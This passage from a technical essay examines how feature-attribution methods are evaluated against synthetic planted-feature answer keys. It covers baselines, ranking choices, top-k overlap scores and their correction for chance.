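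A researcher could generate data with the same distribution as before by drawing x₁ and x₂ as a correlated pair and computing the target as y = x₁ − x₂. This formula uses both features, so both count as planted, but under the association rule only x₁ belongs in the answer key. The finished data can't show which process was used, because the two processes differ only in whether the features produce the target or the target helps to produce the features.

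The association rule can also miss features that matter through interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the product y = x₁x₂ is independent of each feature taken alone, but predicting it requires both. Martin and Haufe use a product of this kind to show that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. (Their printed version uses values of 0 and 1, for which each feature alone is informative.) Formula 8 has a milder form of the problem. Because c matters only through the product a·c, its covariance with the output of a perfect model is zero, so Pattern would miss it completely.

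Newer methods try to reject suppressors without losing interactions. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley averages over the same sets of features as the ordinary Shapley value, but treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand rather than observed them. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets no credit. However, the user has to know which variables cause which, and this generally can't be learned from data alone. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear approximation, such as the one LIME fits, and converts its weights in a similar way to Pattern. PatternLocal did better than its competitors on *XAI-TRIS*, but that benchmark's answer key contains only features tied to the target, so the result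 shows that it recovers the data truth better, not that it describes the model better.

Attributions can also track neither truth very well. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no training images. The first group of networks learned to rely on the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution the area received, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

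The researchers' conclusion that visual prominence drives attributions more than anything the model has learned may be too strong. The networks that had never seen a watermark also became less accurate, from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had one. Their outputs evidently responded to the watermark, so some attribution to it would be true to the model. The study doesn't measure how large that response was.

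### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether an attribution should reflect the model or the data depends on what it is for. They compare marginal and conditional SHAP, which they call interventional and observational.

Marginal and conditional SHAP give different results for a model whose output is C when A and C have a correlation of 0.9. If both features average 0 and both are 1 on a given row, marginal SHAP gives 1 to C and 0 to A. Conditional SHAP gives 0.55 to C and 0.45 to A, because A helps predict the output. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input to the model.

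They argue for being true to the model with the example of a bank that turns down a loan applicant. The applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature the model doesn't use will achieve nothing. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average.

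Chen and colleagues' example of when to be true to the data is a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response and has no interest in the particular model. They ran a planted-feature test for this case. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and computed the response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the planted genes than marginal SHAP at every position in the ranking.

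In a test with correlated features, the method that credited genes the model had dropped got a higher overlap score, even though its ranking described the model less accurately. Anyone who reads that score as a measure of faithfulness to the model would draw the wrong conclusion from this experiment.

Chen and colleagues then kept marginal SHAP and replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. This also recovered more of the planted genes. The attribution method hadn't changed, so the whole improvement came from the model.

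*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) is named for this difficulty. When an attribution does badly, the evaluator can't tell whether to blame the attribution method or the model. Akhavan Rahnama finds the problem in several kinds of evaluation, including those with synthetic answer keys, and holds that an attribution should be true to the model, not to the process that generated the data. That standard is too strict for a user like the biologist, but it seems right for a researcher comparing attribution methods, because a post-hoc method explains whatever model it receives.

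### Making the two truths agree

The most common remedy is to generate independent features, so that no noise feature can replace a planted one. Agarwal and colleagues' generator, SynthGauss, draws rows in ten clusters, with 20 features that are independent and normal within each cluster. The centres lie six units from the origin, each along the axis of a different feature. Each cluster has its own answer key, which includes each feature with 25% probability, and its own random weights between −1 and 1. The labels in a cluster depend on the weighted sum of its included features.

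A theorem accompanies the generator. It has three conditions:

- the features are independent of one another
- the clusters are clearly separated, with distances between them much larger than distances within them
- each cluster has a unique answer key with a clear order of importance.

According to the theorem, the most accurate model under these conditions will rank the features in every cluster as the answer key does. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently in some cluster, one could build a more accurate model with the correct ranking.

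The guarantee covers only the most accurate model possible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it elsewhere as applying to any accurate model. Their logistic regression reaches 81.8% accuracy on the synthetic data and their neural network 90.3%, so the theorem can't apply to the logistic regression. That model also uses a single set of weights for all rows, so it couldn't follow ten different answer keys anyway. Agarwal and colleagues also assert the key step of the proof, that the model with the correct ranking would be more accurate, without showing it. On a finite dataset, two classifiers can both label every row correctly and still rank the features differently.

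A deeper problem is that the features are independent within each cluster but not across the whole dataset. A value near 6 for feature 1 shows that the row belongs to the first cluster, so features 2 to 10 are probably near 0. A model needs this information to apply the right weights. But there is a 75% chance that the answer key for the first cluster omits feature 1. If it does, ablation may lose points for correctly scoring feature 1 as important, because resetting that feature moves the row out of its cluster. Akhavan Rahnama makes a related objection with a plot of four such clusters, in which the answer key for one cluster omits the feature that the nearest decision boundary depends on.

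These problems are not a reason to avoid independent features in a simple regression design, where one formula applies to all rows. The main drawback of using them there is that the test is less realistic and can't show how a method performs on correlated features.

A second remedy is to skip training and set the network's weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues did this for a network that finds the most common colour in an image. To detect a number N among whole numbers, they combine units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, written ReLU:

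I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

The first expression is 1 if x > i and 0 otherwise. The second is therefore 1 only if N − 1 < x ≤ N, which for whole numbers means x = N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Because every pixel of a listed colour changes a count by the same amount, the researchers know exactly which pixels matter. One of their hand-built networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network.

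The drawback is that the networks are untrained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they use the design only as a sanity check. It can prove that a method has a fault, but a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. The equivalent for regression data would be to use the generating formula as the model. The correct features would then be the same for the data and the model, but the test would be trivial, as it would be for a network that reproduced x₀² exactly.

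Akhavan Rahnama prefers a compromise, which is to train a model people can read, such as a logistic regression, and take the answer key from its weights. Any error then comes from the attribution method. But a good result on a simple model doesn't show that the method will work on a complicated one, and each type of model needs its own definition of the key. Even a logistic regression has two candidate keys. OpenXAI uses the weights, which are the same for every row, while Akhavan Rahnama favours the weight times the feature's value, which varies by row. Different attribution methods score well under the two keys, just as saliency and gradient times input gave conflicting results for the two investments.

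### Measuring what the model depends on

A researcher who wants to keep an ordinary trained network can measure the model truth directly, by changing the inputs and recording the effect on the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this for classifiers. For regression, the check on planted features from the previous section needs only one change, with the model's prediction F in place of the target:

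model share of feature i = E[(F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾))²] / (2 · Var(y))

As before, x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same row after redrawing only feature i. The k features with the largest model shares form a second answer key. In the example with A, B, C and D, this key would contain C and D, and the correct attribution would score 1.

This remedy has drawbacks too. Ablation works in almost the same way, so scoring against this key may favour ablation over methods based on slopes. Redrawing x₂ alone changes x₁ − x₂, so the measurement also credits the suppressor x₂, which is a disputed choice. When features are correlated, redrawing one can create rows unlike those the model was trained on, the problem Sundararajan and colleagues saw in deletion tests.

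Zhang and colleagues tested how much this problem affects three evaluation metrics that also change the inputs. They compared each metric's ranking of eight attribution methods with the ranking from the known answer key. For a network that ignored unfamiliar colours, the rank correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81, so the weakest metric was already a poor guide. For a network that responded to them unpredictably, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65.

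When features are independent, redrawing one creates no impossible combinations, and a model's accuracy alone can often settle whether the model uses the features that the target depends on. Let Sᵢ be the share of the target's variance that depends on feature i, computed before training, and let ε be the share that the model leaves unexplained on new rows without label noise. A model that doesn't use feature i must leave at least Sᵢ unexplained, so if ε is smaller than Sᵢ, the model must be using feature i.

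A stricter condition ensures that the feature also matters more to the model than any noise feature does. Redrawing a noise feature doesn't change the target, so any change in the prediction is a change in the model's error, and the noise feature's model share can't exceed ε. For a planted feature, the square root of the model share is at least √Sᵢ − √ε. The planted feature is certain to come out ahead if

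√Sᵢ − √ε > √ε, which means Sᵢ > 4ε

In formula 8 with clipped inputs, the weakest planted feature has a share of about 33%, so a model that explains 92% of the variance is good enough. The rescaled version of formula 13 requires 97%, and the original requires 99.9% because h has a share of only 0.4%.

When a model meets this condition, the planted features are also the k features with the largest model shares, so the main objection to the answer key no longer applies. A low overlap score still does not necessarily mean that the attribution method is wrong, because the condition limits the size of a noise feature's effect but not its slope. An overfitted network may have small, rapid ripples along a noise feature, and saliency would correctly measure them as steep.

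## Training the model and turning attributions into a ranking

When the model's output varies slightly with a noise feature, the score drops only if that feature gets a higher attribution than a planted one. This depends on how well the model fits the formula and on several choices about how to turn the raw attributions into a ranking. Those choices can move a planted feature from the top of the ranking to below the noise features, even with the same model and attribution method.

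### Has the model learned the formula?

The standard network of Shi and colleagues has three layers of 100 units and trains for 1,000 passes through the data. It has 20,000 to 30,000 parameters, depending on how one counts the layers, and only 8,000 training rows, so it can memorise part of the noise. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the formula. The network can also learn little, as it did when the researchers switched to an optimiser called ASGD. An attribution method will still rank every feature for such a network.

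To measure the fit on held-out rows, they introduce the uniform score:

uniform score = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 − |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / (|ŷᵢ| + |yᵢ| + ε) ]

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for row i, yᵢ is the target, N is the number of rows, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A perfect model scores 1. Dividing each error by the size of the numbers involved should make the 15 formulas comparable, since their targets differ in scale. The trouble starts when targets lie near zero, as three predictions with the same error of 0.1 show:

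| Target | Prediction | Relative error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 1.9 | 0.947 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 |

The predictions explain 95% of the target's variance (R² = 0.95), although the average score is only 0.54. Adding 10 to every target and every prediction raises the uniform score to 0.995 and leaves R² unchanged.

The third prediction scores zero because it has the wrong sign. In *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) study a measure that is the same except for ε, and show that opposite signs always earn the worst score, however small the numbers. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports a related problem in forecasting, where relative errors are infinite or very large when the denominator is at or near zero. The uniform score can't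 become infinite, so the same problem is less visible and appears as rows that score close to 0.

A bad model can also score well. Chicco and colleagues take the targets 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 and a model that always predicts 1. It scores 0.88 on their measure, but its R² is −0.35, which is worse than predicting the mean. On y = x₀² with standard normal inputs, a model that always predicts the mean, 1, gets a uniform score of about 0.47. On y = a, where the mean is 0, predicting the mean scores about 0. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean different things for two formulas in the same benchmark, which defeats the purpose of the measure.

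It is better to report held-out R² beside it, though R² has its own problems. One is that label noise lowers the highest achievable value. In one simulation, Koenen and Wright used twelve features with variances of about 1, four each with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The signal then has a variance of 4 · (0.01 + 0.16 + 1) = 4.68 and the noise adds 1, so a perfect model would reach only 4.68/5.68 = 0.82. Their networks averaged 0.81, very close to that limit. However, the four weakest features together supply less than 1% of the signal's variance, so a network could miss all of them and still reach 0.81.

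The researcher knows the target without noise, so it makes sense to compute R² against that, which raises the maximum to 1. The unexplained share of the variance is then the ε that the previous section compared with each feature's strength. A few extreme target values can still dominate R², as in formula 13 with unclipped inputs, and in such cases the uniform score is a useful second check.

Using the formula that generated the data as the model makes the test trivial, but it is a good check on the pipeline. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this in each of its synthetic experiments, then repeats the analysis on a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. A low overlap score with the formula as the model usually points to a bad baseline or a bug in the ranking code. *XAI-Units* (2025) would accept synthetic answer keys only with handcrafted models,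 but a good fit on held-out rows seems to answer much of that objection.

### Scoring only the rows that the model predicts well

Even a good model gets some rows wrong, and on those rows it may have relied on features other than the planted ones. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) therefore scores attributions for classifiers only on the test rows that the model classified correctly. In three synthetic tasks, this kept about 921, 851 and 840 of the 1,000 rows.

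The argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with Katakam's explanation that the errors in the last two tasks come from random error in the labels. If noise flips a label and the model follows the formula, the row is dropped as misclassified even though its prediction was correct. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training rows, including those with noisy labels, so they had probably memorised some of the noise. Comparing predictions with the noise-free labels would separate these two cases.

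Regression predictions are rarely exact, so the researcher has to choose how much error to tolerate when keeping only the rows the model predicts well. A relative tolerance, such as 10% of the target, removes mainly rows with targets near zero. For y = x₀², these are the rows where x₀ is close to 0 and a correct attribution is most likely to lose points, so the filter would raise the overlap score even though the attribution method is no better. A fixed tolerance, perhaps a tenth of the target's standard deviation, is safer. With either tolerance, the model can still have the wrong slope at a point it predicts accurately. I would report the filtered score as a supplement to the score on all rows, along with the share of rows kept.

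### Signs, scales and ties

Most methods give negative attributions to features that lower the prediction. For the model 3x₁ − 5x₂, with both features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients returns 3 and −5. Sorting from highest to lowest would put x₂ below every noise feature, so people usually rank by absolute value. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) mentions the alternative, for SHAP, of reversing all the signs in a row if its values add up to a negative number. In this example, x₂ would then come first with 5, but x₁ would come last with −3.

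Absolute values hide the direction of an effect. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a drawback in medicine, where the sign could show whether a larger hippocampus points towards health or Alzheimer's disease. An overlap test does not need the sign, because the list of planted features it compares against has no signs.

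Slopes also depend on units. If a predicted price rises by 1,000 per square metre, it rises by only 93 per square foot, and saliency shrinks by the same factor. Ablation, integrated gradients and SHAP don't change, because the feature's value grows as its slope shrinks. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that a feature's global SHAP importance in a linear model is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. Standardising every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training stops saliency from depending on units.

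Ties can do more damage than either. Ablation gives exactly zero to any feature that is already at its baseline. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, warns that KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate SHAP, selects features by default and can return exact zeros for the rest. Suppose that there are 10 planted and 100 noise features, and that a method gives nonzero attributions to just four features, all planted. The other 106 are tied for the remaining six places in the top ten:

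- If the sorting routine keeps tied features in column order and the planted features come first, the overlap score is 1.
- If it reverses the column order, the score is 0.4.
- If it breaks ties at random, the score averages (4 + 6 · 6/106) / 10 = 0.43.

Only the random rule gives the method the credit it has earned. Patel turned off the feature selection to avoid the zeros.

Near-ties can also make the ranking unstable, because SHAP and LIME software often relies on random sampling. When Patel reran both on the same 120 rows of census data, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. In the linear simulations of *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), rankings became less stable as the coefficients moved closer together. Swaps among planted features don't affect the overlap score, so the gap that matters is between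 the weakest planted feature and the strongest noise feature.

### One planted feature at three points

Suppose that a network has learned y = x₀² perfectly, except for a faint slope along one noise feature:

F(x) = x₀² + 0.05x₁

The gradient for x₀ is 2x₀. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives

x₀ · ∫₀¹ 2αx₀ dα = x₀²

and ablation gives the same result, x₀² − 0² = x₀². With a baseline of 1, both give x₀² − 1. The table shows the absolute attributions for three rows in which x₁ is −1, with the planted feature first and the noise feature second:

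| x₀ | Saliency | Integrated gradients or ablation, baseline 0 | Integrated gradients or ablation, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.05 | 0 and 0.05 | 1 and 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.99 and 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 and 0.05 | 1 and 0.05 | 0 and 0.1 |
| Average | 0.73 and 0.05 | 0.34 and 0.05 | 0.66 and 0.1 |

At x₀ = 0, the noise feature ranks above the planted feature, x₀, both under saliency and under attribution with a baseline of 0. Both attributions are correct, since x₀ contributes nothing there. At x₀ = 0.1, saliency ranks x₀ first, but the baseline method still ranks the noise feature higher because x₀ contributes only 0.01.

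With standard normal inputs, the noise feature ranks above x₀ on about 2% of rows under saliency and 15% under integrated gradients with a baseline of 0. If all 100 noise features had slopes of 0.05, saliency would still misrank 2% of rows. Integrated gradients would misrank about 29%, because x₀² would have to exceed the largest of 100 noise contributions. Row-by-row scoring would give saliency 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.71 for the same model, although both describe it exactly.

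With a baseline of 1, the planted feature now gets full credit at 0 and none at 1, where the input equals the baseline. It also gets none at −1, two units from the baseline, because the prediction there is the same as at 1. SHAP also gives the feature no credit at 1 and −1 in this example, because the average of x₀² is 1 and its attribution for x₀ is therefore also x₀² − 1.

### Averaging over rows

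Averaging the absolute attributions puts the planted feature first in all three columns of the table. The faint slope stays faint everywhere, while the planted feature has a large effect on at least some rows. The order of operations is crucial, though. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes two versions, one that averages absolute values and one that averages first and then takes the absolute value. For the model above and standard normal inputs, they give:

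| Attribution | Average of absolute values: x₀ and x₁ | Absolute value of average: x₀ and x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.60 and 0.05 | 0 and 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1.00 and 0.04 | 1.00 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0.97 and 0.06 | 0 and 0.05 |

The second version deliberately gives less weight to features whose attributions change sign between rows. That may help when choosing inputs for a classifier, but here it removes the only planted feature in two out of three cases.

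Root-mean-square averaging, which *CIMLA* (2023) uses instead of the more common mean absolute SHAP value, is a safer alternative. For a linear model with independent, standardised features, the result equals the absolute value of each feature's weight. It also favours features with rare but large effects. For example, an attribution of 10 on 1% of rows and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.1 and a root mean square of 1, so it ranks below a constant attribution of 0.5 by mean but above it by root mean square.

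Rescaling each row before averaging can undo the repair. Katakam divides the attributions in each row by their total, then averages these shares to rank features on real data. In the three rows above, with a baseline of 0, the planted feature's shares are 0, 0.17 and 0.95, which average 0.37, so the noise feature ranks first with 0.63. Two of the three rows were chosen near zero, which exaggerates the effect, but on any data this rescaling gives rows with small attributions as much weight as rows with large ones.

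Shi and colleagues also measured how well the top k features of single rows agree with the average over the dataset, and found saliency the most consistent of their four methods. Saliency would also be more consistent in the example above, agreeing on 98% of rows compared with 71% for integrated gradients. This consistency is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the attributions are more accurate.

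### Features that are not centred at zero

A baseline of zeros is also the mean in the data of Shi and colleagues, so their design can't show what happens when the two differ. An earlier simulation by Koenen and Wright can. They trained a network on 2,000 rows of

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and computed attributions for 1,000 test rows. X₁ is normal with mean 0, X₂ is normal with mean 2, X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of rows and 0 otherwise. Both normal features have a variance of 1. For a perfect model, the average absolute attributions under integrated gradients work out as follows:

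| Feature | Zero baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X₂ | 2.02 | 0.80 |
| X₃ | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| X₄ | 0.40 | 0.48 |

X₁ and X₂ have the same coefficient and variance, but a zero baseline makes X₂ look two and a half times as important. A zero baseline would also inflate the importance of a noise feature centred at 2. In the 60% of rows where X₄ is 0, this baseline gives X₄ no attribution, which ties it with any feature the model ignores.

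Koenen and Wright then tested the effect of scaling with twelve equally strong features whose means ranged from −2 to 2. Over 200 repetitions, they correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects. Without scaling, methods with a zero baseline got worse as the effects became less linear, and using the mean as the baseline largely fixed this. Model fit can't explain the difference, because for piecewise linear effects the networks' R² was 0.74 without scaling and 0.75 with standardised features. A linear model's R² was 0.47.

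The mean is therefore a sensible default baseline for regression data, but it isn't always the best one. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) reports that no single baseline was best across several real tabular datasets. Morasso and colleagues warn that a baseline far from the data makes integrated gradients depend mostly on distance. They propose using a point on the boundary between two classes, but a regression model has no such boundary. Repeating the test with a second baseline is an easy way to check whether the score depends on the choice.

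Koenen and Wright's last simulation is close to an overlap test. Only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and for each test row they marked the ten features with the largest absolute attributions. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals the overlap score when both lists have the same length. A random ranking would average 0.5. For linear effects, plain gradients separated the features that affected the target from the rest almost perfectly, even with little training data. For nonlinear effects and large samples, versions of SHAP built for neural networks did better, while gradient times input did poorly.

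In the earlier simulations, the same gradients correlated poorly with the true effects. This is unavoidable for a linear effect, because the slope is the same on every row while the feature's contribution varies. The constant slope also explains why gradients do so well in the ranking, since a planted feature keeps its slope even on rows where its contribution is zero.

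## Computing the top-k overlap score

Once the features are in order, the score takes one line of arithmetic. Let T be the set of the k highest-ranked features, P the set of k planted features, and h the number of features that belong to both. The overlap score is

s = |T ∩ P| / k = h / k

Take a dataset with eight features, of which x₂, x₅ and x₇ are planted, and suppose that a method returns these attributions:

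| Feature | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Planted | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The top three features by absolute value are x₂, x₅ and x₃. Of these, x₂ and x₅ are planted, so the score is 2/3, or 0.667. The planted feature x₇ ranks fourth, behind the noise feature x₃, but the score would be the same if x₇ ranked last.

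### One score under several names

Precision is the share of the selected features that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct features that the method selected. Here they and F1 are all the same number:

precision = h/|T| = h/k and recall = h/|P| = h/k, because both sets have k members

F1 = 2h / (|T| + |P|) = 2h/2k = h/k

When k equals the number of planted features, each noise feature in the top k displaces exactly one planted feature, so there are as many false positives as false negatives. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore equal, and a paper needs to report only one of them.

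Krishna and colleagues use the same fraction to compare two attribution methods and call it feature agreement. Agarwal and colleagues keep that name when they score methods against an answer key.

The top-k overlap score is equivalent to R-precision in search engine evaluation, with features in place of documents. For a query with R relevant documents, R-precision is the share of the top R results that are relevant. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* also calls this the break-even point, because precision and recall are equal there. With k planted features, there is a good reason to use k as the cutoff, since it is the only one at which a perfect ranking has both perfect precision and perfect recall. For retrieval in general, the chapter describes it as somewhat unclear why the break-even point should matter more than any other cutoff.

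Image researchers also use this measure, under the name relevance rank accuracy. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines it as the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the correct region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses it. The formula is the same, but both papers rank pixels by signed relevance rather than by magnitude. That rule would put x₅ last among the eight features above and make x₂, x₇ and x₄ the top three. The score would still be 0.667, but for a different pair of planted features.

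A fourth name, Recall@k, appears in a test of TabPFN-Wide, a 2025 neural network that makes predictions from tables with thousands of columns, such as gene measurements. The model's internal attention weights control how much each column influences the predicted label. Its developers averaged these weights over rows and layers to get one importance score per feature. To check the scores, they generated 50-row, two-class datasets with scikit-learn. The datasets had 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 features, of which 3, 5 or 7 were informative. They used five random seeds for each of the 15 combinations.

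The baseline was a random forest of 200 decision trees, which ranks features by how much they help separate the classes. TabPFN-Wide recovered the informative features about as well as the forest did. This result is only relative, and the test is hard for both models. With 50 rows and 5,000 noise features, the strongest chance correlation between a noise feature and the label is typically about 0.5, so any model will rank some noise features above real ones. A low Recall@k in this design may reflect the shortage of rows more than a fault in the ranking.

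The Jaccard index is a slightly different measure. It divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

J = h / (2k − h) = s / (2 − s)

In the example, J is 2/4, or 0.5, although the method found two thirds of the planted features. J is always lower than s except at 0 and 1, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the method. The two measures always put methods in the same order for a single ranking, but their averages across datasets may not. A method with an s of 0.6 on both of two datasets averages 0.6, and one with 0.1 and 1 averages 0.55. Their Jaccard averages are 0.43 and 0.53, which reverses the order, because J rises faster as s approaches 1.

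Jaccard is also called intersection over union, or IoU. Shi and colleagues use IoU in their image experiments, but the conversion formula doesn't apply there. They compare the true patch with the smallest rectangle around the top k pixels, and that rectangle usually contains more than k pixels. A few stray pixels near the corners can make it cover the whole image. The patch is 32 by 32 pixels and the image is 224 by 224, so a rectangle covering the whole image has an IoU of 0.020. Two of their networks never learned the task, and most IoU values for those networks are about 0.02 or lower.

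A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes another variant that counts the features in only one of the two sets. When the sets are the same size, this count is 2k(1 − s), so it also adds no information beyond s.

### What a random ranking scores

With eight features, a score of 0.667 isn't hard to get by luck. In a random ranking, each planted feature has probability k/d of landing in the top k. The expected number of hits is therefore k · k/d, and dividing by k gives an expected score of k/d. In the example, this chance level is 3/8, or 0.375.

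The full distribution comes from counting. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k features out of d, where C(d, k) is the number of possible selections. To get exactly h hits, the ranking must pick h of the k planted features and k − h of the d − k noise features:

P(h hits) = C(k, h) · C(d − k, k − h) / C(d, k)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the odds in a lottery. For three planted features out of eight, there are 56 possible selections:

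| Planted features found | Overlap score | Jaccard | Selections | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 30 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 15 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

A random ranking does at least as well as the method in the example 29% of the time.

The standard deviation has a simple form. The variance of h is k · (k/d) · (1 − k/d) · (d − k)/(d − 1). Dividing by k² and taking the square root leaves

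standard deviation of s = (1 − k/d) / √(d − 1)

With 10 planted and 100 noise features, the score of a random ranking has a mean of 10/110 = 0.091 and a standard deviation of 0.909/√109 = 0.087. Its top 10 contains no planted features 37% of the time and exactly one 41% of the time. The score is 0.3 or more about 5% of the time and 0.4 or more about 0.6% of the time, so even a moderate score is good evidence that a ranking is better than random.

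With 1 planted and 100 noise features, the score of a random ranking has a mean of 1/101 = 0.0099 and a standard deviation of 0.099, but these figures describe the distribution poorly because every score is either 0 or 1. A random ranking scores 1 with probability 1/101, and a ranking that places the planted feature second gets no partial credit.

The usual way to remove the chance level is to rescale the score so that a random ranking averages 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

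corrected score = (s − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

In the example, this is (0.667 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.467, so the method's overlap is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* also corrects the size of an overlap for chance, but uses it to measure how consistent feature-selection procedures are, since they often choose different features when the training data change.

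The corrected score of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1) for every k, because dividing by 1 − k/d cancels the same factor in the uncorrected score's standard deviation. With about 100 features, this is close to 0.1. The shape of the distribution still depends on k, as the case of a single planted feature shows.

Corrected scores can be negative. In the example, a method that finds none of the planted features gets −0.6, and one that finds only one gets −0.067. Rounding negative scores up to 0 would bias any average. Random rankings of the eight features would then average 0.14 instead of 0.

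When most of the features count as correct, even a random ranking scores high. Krishna and colleagues computed feature agreement with k = 5 on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three, so the lowest possible agreement is 0.6, and two random rankings average 5/7, or about 0.71.

For the news articles that Krishna and colleagues tested, k was 11, a quarter of the average number of words, so chance agreement was only about 0.25. Saliency and gradient times input agreed at 0.61 on this text. That is lower than the average for random rankings on COMPAS, but it is about 0.48 after correcting for chance. Krishna and colleagues saw more disagreement on text than on tables, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. For feature agreement, part of that difference would appear even if every ranking were random.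 Chance doesn't explain the difference in their rank correlations, because these average zero for random rankings of any length.

The formula for the chance level assumes a particular scoring procedure, which the software may not follow. Scoring random rankings with the same code as the real ones can reveal a mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues include random rankings in this way, and describe their feature agreement score as an average over every possible cutoff, from one feature to all of them. Under that description, a random ranking should score about 0.52 on a credit dataset with 23 features and 0.54 on a census dataset with 13, but the published values are 0.149 and 0.188.

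These values would make sense if the cutoff ran only over the top quarter of the features, rounded up. Averaging over cutoffs of 1 to 6 for the credit data and 1 to 4 for the census data gives 0.152 and 0.192. This is a guess about the code, but the random baseline is useful even without an explanation. SHAP's score of 0.195 on the credit data is slightly better than the random score of 0.149, but it would be far worse than chance if chance were 0.52.

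### Cutoffs above or below the number of planted features

The identities above hold only when the cutoff equals the number of planted features. If a researcher inspects the top m features instead, precision is h/m and recall is h/k, and they separate. With 10 planted and 100 noise features, perfect and random rankings give:

| Cutoff m | Precision, perfect ranking | Recall, perfect ranking | Precision, random ranking | Recall, random ranking |
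|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

If the cutoff m is smaller than the number of planted features, even a perfect ranking has a recall below 1, but high precision is easier to reach. For example, with ten planted features and m = 5, a method that ranks the five strongest first and the other five below all the noise features has a precision of 1. If m is larger than the number of planted features, precision can't reach 1, and high recall is easier to reach because planted features can rank lower and still count.

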